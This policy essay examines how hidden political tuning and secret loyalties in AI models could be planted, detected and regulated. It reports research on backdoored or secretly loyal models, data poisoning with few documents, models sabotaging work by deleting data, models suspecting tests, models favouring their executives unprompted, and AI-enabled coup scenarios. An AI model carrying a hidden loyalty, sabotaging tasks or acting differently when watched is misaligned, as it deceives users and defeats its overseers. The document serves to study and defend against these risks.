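Reading is most practical for fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than pretraining data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their models on 6,000 conversations, which one person could read in 100 hours at a minute each. Pretraining data is far too large for that. If a collection of 10 billion documents contained 10,000 planted ones, a filter that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 9,900 planted documents and about 10 million others. Only about one flagged document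 in a thousand would be planted.

Reading the training data also fails to reveal a slant if the examples that cause it look harmless. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers about a single subject. The political sets were factually defensible and passed content moderation. Two of them contained answers to the same 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, one from the right and one from the left. The models trained on them also moved right or left on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment.

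Sets that resembled ordinary business data had nearly as much effect. Fifty answers about workplace problems, written in the style of an HR consultant, moved the model left about 90 percent as far as the left-leaning economics set did. Practical finance answers had roughly three-quarters of the effect of the economics sets, whether they leaned left or right. Sets about musical taste also shifted the model, one in the voice of a conservative country fan and another in the voice of a progressive who prefers pop and hip-hop.

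A reader checking the HR answers would see normal professional advice. Even a reader who knew their political effect could not tell whether somebody had chosen them for it, because a company could also train on them with no political aim. A balanced data set can also shift a model's politics. Training on the economics answers that the researchers wrote to be balanced moved the model to the right.

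The effect is probably weaker in commercial training, which uses a much broader mixture of examples. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal number of general examples, the left-leaning set lost about half its effect and the right-leaning set lost most of its effect. On Google's Gemma 3, a smaller model, the left-leaning set had about half the effect it had on GPT-4.1, and the right-leaning set had about a fifth.

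The study also describes a check that auditors can run without fine-tuning a model. They put five of the training examples into a prompt for the original model and see which way its answers on other subjects move. This often shows the direction of the slant that fine-tuning would produce, although it underestimates the size of the slant and misses it entirely on some subjects. Auditors who have the training data should therefore test its effect on a model as well as read it.

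### Records of data and training

Even a complete set of training data doesn't show who added an example or when. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that developers keep records that do. Developers would store the address and date for each web page, and the name of the model that wrote any AI-generated text. They would also log every filter and edit, and save cryptographically signed snapshots of the model during training, along with its data sources, settings and test results. Hashes like those used in attestation would reveal later alterations, and some storage systems prevent anyone from overwriting a record.

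If a model began to favour one party, investigators could use the snapshots to find when the slant appeared, and the log to find what data the developer had added just before. Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to approve each data set change and each release, and a record of who approved it. A similar rule for system prompts might have prevented the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump in February 2025, which xAI blamed on an employee who had not asked anyone. If the instruction had gone through anyway, the record would have shown who else agreed to it.

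These records slow down work, and saving everything at every step of training would take an enormous amount of storage. Training also includes some randomness, so an auditor who repeats it from the records may get a slightly different model and be unable to rule out tampering.

A more serious problem is that an owner who orders political tuning could also approve it and control the log. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with foreign states, disloyal insiders, terrorists and AI systems that act against their developers. Records would constrain such an owner only if somebody outside the company could inspect them, or at least held copies of hashes made when the records were written. To hide the tuning, the owner would then have to get staff to falsify the log as they wrote it.

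Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. That is reasonable for a bias that affects most political answers, since matched questions would reveal it. The reasoning is weaker for a bias that appears only when a user mentions specific legislation. AuditBench's auditor found such a bias once in 16 runs of ordinary chat.

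### From research models to commercial ones

Planted aims may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add them with a short period of narrow fine-tuning, which, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A company that worked the same aim into months of ordinary training might leave less obvious traces. Commercial models are also generally larger than research models and have many accidental quirks that can distract an auditor.

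Another difference is that a model might recognise an audit and behave differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without mentioning it. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how well Petri's coding conversations passed for real ones. The average score was 4.6 percent, rising to 32.8 percent when the auditing program had real system prompts, tools and code. The added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated, so recognition may not have mattered much in that case.

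The experiment closest to a real commercial audit used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and left two without that aim. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher had two hours to review the results. He sorted all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each of the other two. Random guessing would get all five right about 3 percent of the time.

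Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. Petri's notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them. If 20 conversations out of 2,000 show clear sabotage, the average barely changes. An aim limited to one country's election could be missed in the same way.

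This test was easier than detecting hidden political tuning would be, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their actions, some of which were blatant. The auditor was also an Anthropic employee looking for a threat to Anthropic. If a company's owner had ordered a political change, an employee with the same tools might find it but would then have to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

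## Disclosure rules and the US order on politically neutral AI

An outside auditor can examine only what the developer releases. A large customer can demand more, and the US government has started to do so. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets political conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy.

### What the order forbids

The US order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) built according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also "shall not intentionally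 encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs".

The order makes an exception for partisan judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model can therefore write a speech against immigration if a user asks for one. A vendor can apparently also sell a model with a built-in partisan view, as long as users can easily find out about it. The rule therefore prohibits only partisan judgments that someone built in on purpose and that users can't readily see, which is almost exactly hidden political tuning. An unintended slant does not break this rule, though it might break the requirement to be neutral. The two requirements are not fully consistent, since a model with an openly partisan system prompt would be transparent but hardly a "nonpartisan tool".

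The order gives three examples of biased AI, all of bias to the left. One is evidently Gemini's image generator. The order attributes the bias to the model's training, although the reported cause was an instruction that Google added to users' requests. The order doesn't mention Grok, even though five months earlier users had found that it had been instructed to shield Musk and Trump. The rule as written would cover both the Gemini and Grok cases.

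The US order covers only federal purchases. It states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, so a company could sell agencies a neutral model and secretly bias the one it offers to the public. The order also gives users and rival companies no right to enforce it in court.

### What vendors must hand over

The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, to write the detailed rules. The rules had to let vendors comply "through disclosure of the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". The office's director issued them on December 11, 2025, in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI".

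| When | What the agency asks for |
|---|---|
| Always | The policy on acceptable uses; a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test scores; user guides; a way for users to report biased answers |
| If the agency decides it needs more | System prompts; training that affects factual accuracy; the kinds of output that filters block; bias tests, such as matched political prompts; training done abroad; changes made to comply with foreign rules; changes made by a reseller |
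| Not at all, where practicable | Weights and other sensitive technical data |

Agencies therefore don't have to request the most useful evidence of hidden political tuning. An agency that asked only for the minimum would not have seen the line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore certain sources. Even an agency that asked for the prompt would see only the version in use at the time of sale. The memo only advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features.

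The item on foreign rules is more promising because a Chinese developer would have to describe how it changed its model to comply with China's content rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not done this publicly.

All these documents go to the agency, and the memo does not require anyone to publish them. Journalists and voters therefore learn nothing new about the model, and employees who use it might not either.

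Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so a vendor can give generic answers. Complaints about biased answers often go only to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. An OMB memo from April 2025 required independent evaluation of AI that agencies buy, but the new memo doesn't mention it.

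The memo exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It also exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, but recommends that agencies check them before use. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

A vendor that breaks the rules gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it fails, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system. Vought also tells agencies to write into contracts that these requirements are material to payment. That wording could expose a dishonest vendor, such as one that hands over a fake system prompt, to the False Claims Act. Under that law, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, which might be far more than the contract was worth.

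### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

GSA, which had arranged cheap federal access to Grok in 2025, spent most of 2026 rewriting its contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out in March and banned intentional partisan judgments. It omitted the exception for judgments that users can see, so disclosure would no longer have excused them. The draft also let GSA test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" at any time without revealing its tests.

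After complaints from industry, GSA published a milder draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft dropped a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and protected model weights and trade secrets. Under the draft, GSA would have to explain to a contractor in writing what was wrong and why before ending a contract and charging for removal.

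Contractors were still unhappy. Many of them resell or host other companies' models, and an industry coalition wrote that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the data analysis company Palantir called it irrational to hold the company responsible for models it doesn't control. This objection is strong when political tuning is hidden, because a developer that conceals a change from users would presumably conceal it from resellers too.

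GSA's final clause took effect on October 19. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. The deleted ban was the sentence that came closest to prohibiting hidden political tuning, although the president's order still applies to the agencies that buy through GSA.

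Some useful provisions remain. A contractor must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, which might include edits like those made to Grok's prompt in July 2025. The government can still run its own tests and can suspend a model at any time.

The clause also caps what a contractor owes for removing a system after a termination at 25 percent of the order's value. Grok cost each agency 42 cents, so the cap on a new order at that price would be about ten cents. Losing access to larger contracts would be a much more serious penalty.

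Other agencies kept closer to the original order. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) made the memo's requirements mandatory in its purchasing. On October 20, the Pentagon issued standard contract language and a form on which officials choose how much disclosure to ask for (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). An earlier Pentagon strategy had ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem.

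No agency appears to have cancelled a contract because a model was politically biased. Hickok, whose organisation belongs to a coalition that complained about Grok, wrote in March that the government was expanding its use of Grok despite the model's answers about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. Grok was available on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people. A White House official had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign of them. Agencies have to update existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and xAI's contract runs until early 2027.

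### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act also applies to chatbots sold to the public. Article 5 bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently because of it, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. Secretly steering voters toward a party might meet the first two conditions, but it is much less clear that a changed vote counts as significant harm.

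Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template asks for the main data collections and the web domains that supplied the most text. Readers could notice from the summary that a developer had left out most of the newspapers on one political side, but they could not see a system prompt, and a few hundred slanted fine-tuning examples would be lumped into a general category.

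EU officials can learn more than the public because most developers must, on request, give them technical documents that explain the key design choices and what the model is meant to optimise. This is probably the Act's best tool against hidden political tuning, if officials have a reason to ask and developers write the documents honestly.

The Act also classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to influence how people vote, which will bring stricter duties once the high-risk rules take effect. But this classification depends on the purpose the developer states, and a developer with a secret political purpose would state a different one.

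Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required AI developers to post a summary of their training data. The summary must state whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. A company that had removed conservative or progressive sources for political reasons would have to disclose this, lie about it or omit it. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

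California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophes, such as mass deaths. SB 53 also punishes false statements about those risks, but not false statements about a model's politics. On enforcement, Crowell & Moring reports that New York's attorney general created a special AI unit in November 2026.

| Rule | Applies to | Would it reach hidden political tuning? |
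|---|---|---|
| US order and OMB memo | Models that federal agencies buy | Yes on paper; in practice only if the agency asks for prompts and tests |
| GSA's final clause | Purchases under GSA's terms | Partly, through government tests and notice of changes |
| EU ban on manipulation | AI systems in the EU | Only with significant harm |
| EU training summary | General-purpose models in the EU | Only if it shows in the main data sources |
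| California AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to Californians | Only changes to training data |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | The largest developers | No |

None of these rules makes a developer publish its system prompt or model spec.

### What developers publish voluntarily

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and updated it in December 2025. The document tells OpenAI's models not to steer users toward an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to treat political views even-handedly, use neutral words and generally keep its opinions on heated issues to itself. It also asks Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution covers only the general-access Claude models, not specialised ones.

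The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* mentions both documents but argues that they lack the detail outsiders would need to check a model's behaviour against its developer's stated intentions. It adds that most companies publish nothing similar.

Published system prompts are even rarer. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic released Claude 3's prompt as a one-off in March 2024, then began publishing prompts regularly that August and promised to log changes. Even Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete, and xAI's archive is probably out of date. Whoever hosts an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's or Meta's, writes its system prompt, so there may be hundreds of prompts.

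Model cards vary too. Hickok writes that xAI released Grok 4 without one. In a later card, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about how the company was reducing it. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

### Punishing a false statement

A company that publishes a fake prompt or spec could break laws that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. A false claim that a chatbot has no political instructions might well count. The FTC would have a weaker case against a company that made only a vague promise of balance or said nothing.

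The FTC has already acted against a company for claiming its AI was unbiased, though the case did not involve political bias. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The company agreed to stop making unsupported claims, and the settlement included no fine.

Penalties can be large when customers have lost money. Volkswagen and its subsidiary Porsche paid American car owners more than $9.5 billion after the FTC and others sued over false "clean diesel" advertising. Each owner had a car that polluted more and was worth less than promised. But someone who used a secretly slanted chatbot for free would have difficulty identifying a loss.

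Securities law protects investors instead. In the usual fraud case, the government or shareholders must show that a false statement mattered to investors and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Secret political tuning might matter to investors if its discovery could make a company lose many customers or its government contracts, but Grok's history suggests that the loss may be too small to matter to them.

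No regulator or court seems to have punished an AI developer for lying about its chatbot's politics. The nearest attempt came in July 2025, when Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers could violate the state's consumer protection law, but he was objecting to the chatbots' opinions and had no evidence of a secret instruction. Officials who use a consumer protection law this way punish companies for answers the officials dislike, whether or not anyone has lied.

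### Who should judge neutrality

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wants Congress to make the largest developers publish their models' intended values, their political bias tests and the changes they make after initial training. It argues that "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set", but does not want the government to choose those values. With these disclosures, customers could leave a company that was steering its model toward a political goal, and courts could compare a company's conduct with what its competitors had disclosed.

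Its evidence for deliberate bias is weaker than its argument for disclosure. When someone on social media suggested that OpenAI bias its model toward better policies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". That could easily have been a joke, and the institute doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything. Its examples also concern only bias against the right, but readers who worry more about Grok than about ChatGPT have just as much reason to want the documents.

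Critics mostly accept disclosure but object to officials deciding what is neutral. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). A company could reasonably conclude from this that a slant to the left would get it into more trouble than a slant to the right. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but warns that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worries that officials could label content ideological as a reason not to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks GSA's final clause still leaves some room for such pressure, though less than the drafts did. Will (2026) quotes both in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders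 react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

The order contains both a disclosure rule and a neutrality requirement. The disclosure rule is its exception for judgments that are visible to users, which an official can apply without deciding which politics are correct. For the requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", someone has to judge what counts as neutral, and GSA's clause gives that role to the government, with any benchmarks it chooses. Secret tests are harder to train for, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether an examiner with a political interest is being fair.

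The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, considers who could detect a model that secretly favoured the president or another senior official. The bodies best placed to look, including the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalty to their own superiors.

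The executive branch also has power over developers because it awards their contracts, licenses chip exports and brings antitrust cases. The foundation's example of political pressure comes from the Biden administration, whose officials pressed social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. A more recent example is what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's models after it had a dispute with the Pentagon about military uses. The dispute was not about political slant, but it showed other developers how much business they could lose.

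In a shorter version of the foundation's article, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that a company will politically bias its own model, without an official asking, if it expects faster approval or an advantage in winning a contract. Such hidden tuning would leave no order for investigators to find. The argument is about incentives, and the article gives no case of an AI developer doing this.

The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, with legal authority to test the models that agencies use and to publish results where possible. A partisan majority in Congress could pressure the evaluator, though the accountability office has some protection because its head serves a 15-year term. Publishing the evaluator's methods and older test questions would protect it further. Outside researchers can start testing now, because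 many officials use the same commercial chatbots as the public.

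## Political tuning of AI that is built or used in secret

Outside researchers can test a chatbot that both officials and the public use, but not one they can't access. Some models run only inside the company that built them, where they write code, advise managers and help train their successors. Others run on classified government networks. A public chatbot may also contain a change that only a few people know about.

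Governments already rely heavily on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

### How secrecy changes the calculation

According to the deterrence argument, hidden tuning isn't worthwhile for an AI system's owner if the benefit is smaller than the expected penalty plus the burden of concealment. Building or using the system in secret increases the benefit and reduces both the expected penalty and the burden of concealment.

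The chance of exposure falls because no outsider sees the answers, so exposure depends on insiders. If n people know about the tuning and each independently has a chance q of revealing it, the chance that it comes out is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 percent, the chance of exposure is 95 percent when 300 people know, 26 percent when 30 know, and 5 percent when five know. In the earlier example, where a developer gained 100 from tuning and lost 1,000 if caught, tuning broke even at a 10 percent chance of exposure, which corresponds to about ten people. The real chance is probably lower, because an owner can choose loyal people and leaking from a classified project can mean prison. If q is 0.1 percent, the chance of exposure with 30 people is only 3 percent.

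Hiding a political change also takes little extra work in a classified project, which already has restricted access and confidentiality agreements. A company with a public chatbot, by contrast, may have to maintain a fake prompt alongside the real one.

The benefit of political tuning may be larger when AI is built or used in secret, since a model used to draft intelligence assessments or advise a minister can influence decisions without having to persuade voters. If the model also gives its owner power over the regulators, courts or legislators who would impose the penalty, there may be no penalty. If p is the chance of detection, r is the chance that the owner uses this power to escape the penalty, and L is the full penalty, the expected penalty is p × (1 − r) × L. With p at 30 percent and L at 1,000, raising r from zero to 80 percent cuts the expected penalty from 300 to 60, which is less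 than the benefit of tuning worth 100. Volkswagen's emissions software, by contrast, gave the company no influence over the authorities that pursued it.

An AI system used inside an organisation may favour the person in charge without anyone having intended it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight leading models made investment recommendations for a fictional company over 5,757 trials. The models favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being instructed to. An auditor who found that a minister's AI adviser favoured the minister would have to rule out this kind of unintended slant before alleging a secret order.

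### AI that replaces people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most developed case that AI could put its owner beyond punishment. Anyone seizing power illegally has traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse or warn others. If AI does their work, the person seizing power no longer needs their consent.

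The paper identifies three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI workforces that obey only them. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties, which might pass to later models if the loyal systems help build them. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. The paper recommends rules against AI helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems among several institutions.

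The full coup scenario requires AI that can replace much of an army or civil service, and several institutions would have to adopt the compromised systems before anyone noticed. But an owner can weaken deterrence without a coup. A model could prevent a penalty by helping a governing party win one close election, or by helping an agency steer investigators away from the model's supplier.

### The case for technical defences against secret loyalties

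*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that public scrutiny will not be enough. Markets, governance and scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer declares, for example in a model spec, because people know what to object to. A concealed loyalty is meant to escape all three, so the paper calls for technical defences.

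According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors, users or other people affected. The actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive. A secret loyalty to a president or party would be hidden political tuning, but one to a retailer that wanted more sales would not.

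A secret loyalty can be narrow or broad both in when it takes effect and in what the model does. The model might favour its principal only in response to a particular signal, or look for opportunities in every conversation. It might take one fixed action, or use its own judgement about what would help. The instruction that made Grok ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump was narrow in both respects. A broad loyalty might slant a budget forecast one day and a hiring recommendation the next, with no repeated phrase for anyone to notice.

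The strongest evidence comes from Lamerton and Roger's experiment, in which audits that examined only the models' answers failed to expose a planted loyalty. According to the paper's summary, questioning the models directly never worked, even when auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. Other studies have separately demonstrated some of the techniques that a more ambitious attempt to plant one would need.

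The paper's real-world example, Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, is weaker. The searches were probably unintended and so don't meet the paper's own definition. The words "whether deliberate or not" in the summary are a partial concession of this point. Users also noticed the searches quickly, so they are hardly an example of scrutiny failing.

Researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties, and it is unclear whether current methods can produce broad ones. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, but may gain them soon. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives another reason for doubt: training often has unintended effects. In one experiment, models trained only on insecure code endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. People might notice a loyalty that spread like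 this, much as they noticed Grok's answers about South Africa. In a secret project, though, outsiders would not see the failed attempts, and the developer could keep trying.

**The research programme.** Kwon and colleagues propose five directions:

1. Build research models with known loyalties, from narrow to broad, so that others can study them.
2. Measure how well existing methods of detecting and removing hidden behaviour work on those models.
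3. Establish which ways of installing a loyalty are practical.
4. Find out whether attackers can also compromise the systems that monitor a model. If they can, defenders may need monitors from an independent source.
5. Test whether a model's internal activity reveals that it gives one person or group special weight, and whether developers can remove a loyalty without knowing what triggers it.

A reader of the summary objected that this research could also help people build secretly loyal AI. One of the authors agreed and suggested that researchers could publish what they learn from such models without explaining how they made them.

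The short list of plausible principals gives the proposal one practical advantage. An auditor could test how a model treats its developer's owner, the head of government and a few major states, and compare each with similar people or countries. This form of matched-question test is easier than searching for any possible hidden aim. In a secret project, however, the owner's staff may be the only people with access to run it, and better tools don't raise the chance of exposure if the suspect decides when to use them. The proposal therefore also includes non-technical recommendations, that governments buy AI from several vendors and obtain their testing tools independently of the systems they test.

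### Kokotajlo's case against training AI in secret

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Since the AI would do much of the research, they would also need fewer human staff than earlier secret projects did, so few people would be in a position to object.

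Kokotajlo predicts that "only a few dozen people" would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

Most of the essay is about losing control of AI, but some of the decisions Kokotajlo imagines are political. A communications team wants the AI's help to defeat the company's critics, and a government wants its help against foreign propaganda. The AI's research also reaches a conclusion that is very inconvenient for the people in power, and the project has to decide whether to retrain the AI until it stops giving that answer. Retraining it would be hidden political tuning, though the people who ordered it might think they were correcting an error.

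He also explains why even a badly motivated company would tell the White House. If the president knew nothing about the project, a whistleblower's report might prompt the government to close it. A president who had already agreed to protect the technology from China would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Telling one powerful official could therefore make the company less likely to be penalized if the project were exposed.

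Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union. He concludes that secrecy might keep information from Americans but not from China. He used to share Bostrom's worry that openness would speed up a dangerous race, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway.

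He wants companies to announce the best test results of their internal models, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models, and publish their reasons for believing them safe. Employees could criticise those reasons in public without asking permission. He doesn't want companies to publish the models' weights, because terrorists could use them. For political tuning, the outside access matters most, because researchers could put matched questions to a model that ordinary customers never see. They would still miss a bias that appears only in a private version made for a president, unless they could test that version too.

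These are forecasts, and the "few dozen" is a guess. A commenter on the essay also doubted that publicity would spread power. The commenter argued that if developers informed the president, power would move to the president, and if they told everyone, the government would probably take over. This is a fair objection to the hope that transparency leads to democratic control, but exposing a political aim is a more modest goal and requires only that some independent people can examine the system.

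### Whether a large project can stay hidden

Hibbard disputes that an advanced project could remain secret. He had earlier pointed to processors, electricity and network traffic as signs that governments could detect. In his 2016 defence of the transparency petition, he also argues that an AI gains knowledge by interacting with the world, which makes an early human-level system hard to conceal. He expects governments to find and stop secret projects if public opinion demands it, and hopes that the best developers will refuse to work on them.

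A very large data centre is probably hard to hide, but outsiders can only estimate from the building and its electricity use how much computing a developer is doing, not what the developer is training the model to favour. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of general text and then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of slanted examples. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, the fine-tuning adds a millionth to the total. Planting a hidden behaviour can take even less text. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents were enough to do this in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A developer can also slant a model's answers through its system prompt, which requires no training.

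A model's interactions with the world are a better clue, because a model that talks to many people produces many answers to examine. But one that writes briefings for a single cabinet produces very few, and its readers may have ordered the slant. Hibbard also relies on governments for detection, which doesn't help if the project is the government's own.

### Letting some people see

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, there are several ways to let a limited number of people check a secret system.

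| Remedy | What it could catch | Whom the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with confidential access | Slanted prompts, training examples and scoring rules | The inspectors, and whoever appoints them |
| A spec with some passages blacked out | A political rule in the spec | The experts who read the hidden passages; the company not to use a second spec |
| Several people approving each change | An employee who acts alone | The approvers, and whoever can dismiss them |
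| Whistleblower protection | Tuning that at least one unhappy insider knows about | The person who receives the report |
| US and Chinese monitors in data centres | Tuning during the training of advanced models | The two governments not to collude |

Inspectors can read what a company will not publish. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had formal powers to investigate developers of general-purpose models, though Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". California's arrangement is narrower. According to CalMatters, SB 53 provides for large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and exempts these summaries from public records requests. This extends oversight to unreleased models, but the summaries would not have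 to disclose that a model favours a political party.

In June 2026, members of both parties in the US House released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

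Inspectors are most useful when they can choose what to look at, because a company that selects the files can leave out the slanted ones. At least some inspectors should answer to a legislature or court, not to the government whose AI they may be checking.

If a classified project publishes its model's spec with some passages blacked out, outside experts with security clearance could read those passages and confirm that none contains an instruction to favour the governing party. They would also need to test the model, because reading the spec would not show whether the model follows it.

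Requiring several people to approve every change would stop a lone employee more easily than it would stop an owner, who can dismiss anyone who refuses. Kwon and colleagues therefore want developers to restrict access to the training process even for executives. The approval rule would be stronger if one approver worked for somebody else, such as an outside auditor. Each extra approver is also another person who might reveal a secret change.

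### Protection for people who speak up

If exposure depends on insiders, laws that protect them make it more likely. Kokotajlo's experience shows the pressure they can face. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in 2024 he risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Those laws leave people who report hidden political tuning unprotected for the same reason.

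The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. The leading proposal to protect AI whistleblowers is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed as still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act also includes a version of these protections. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

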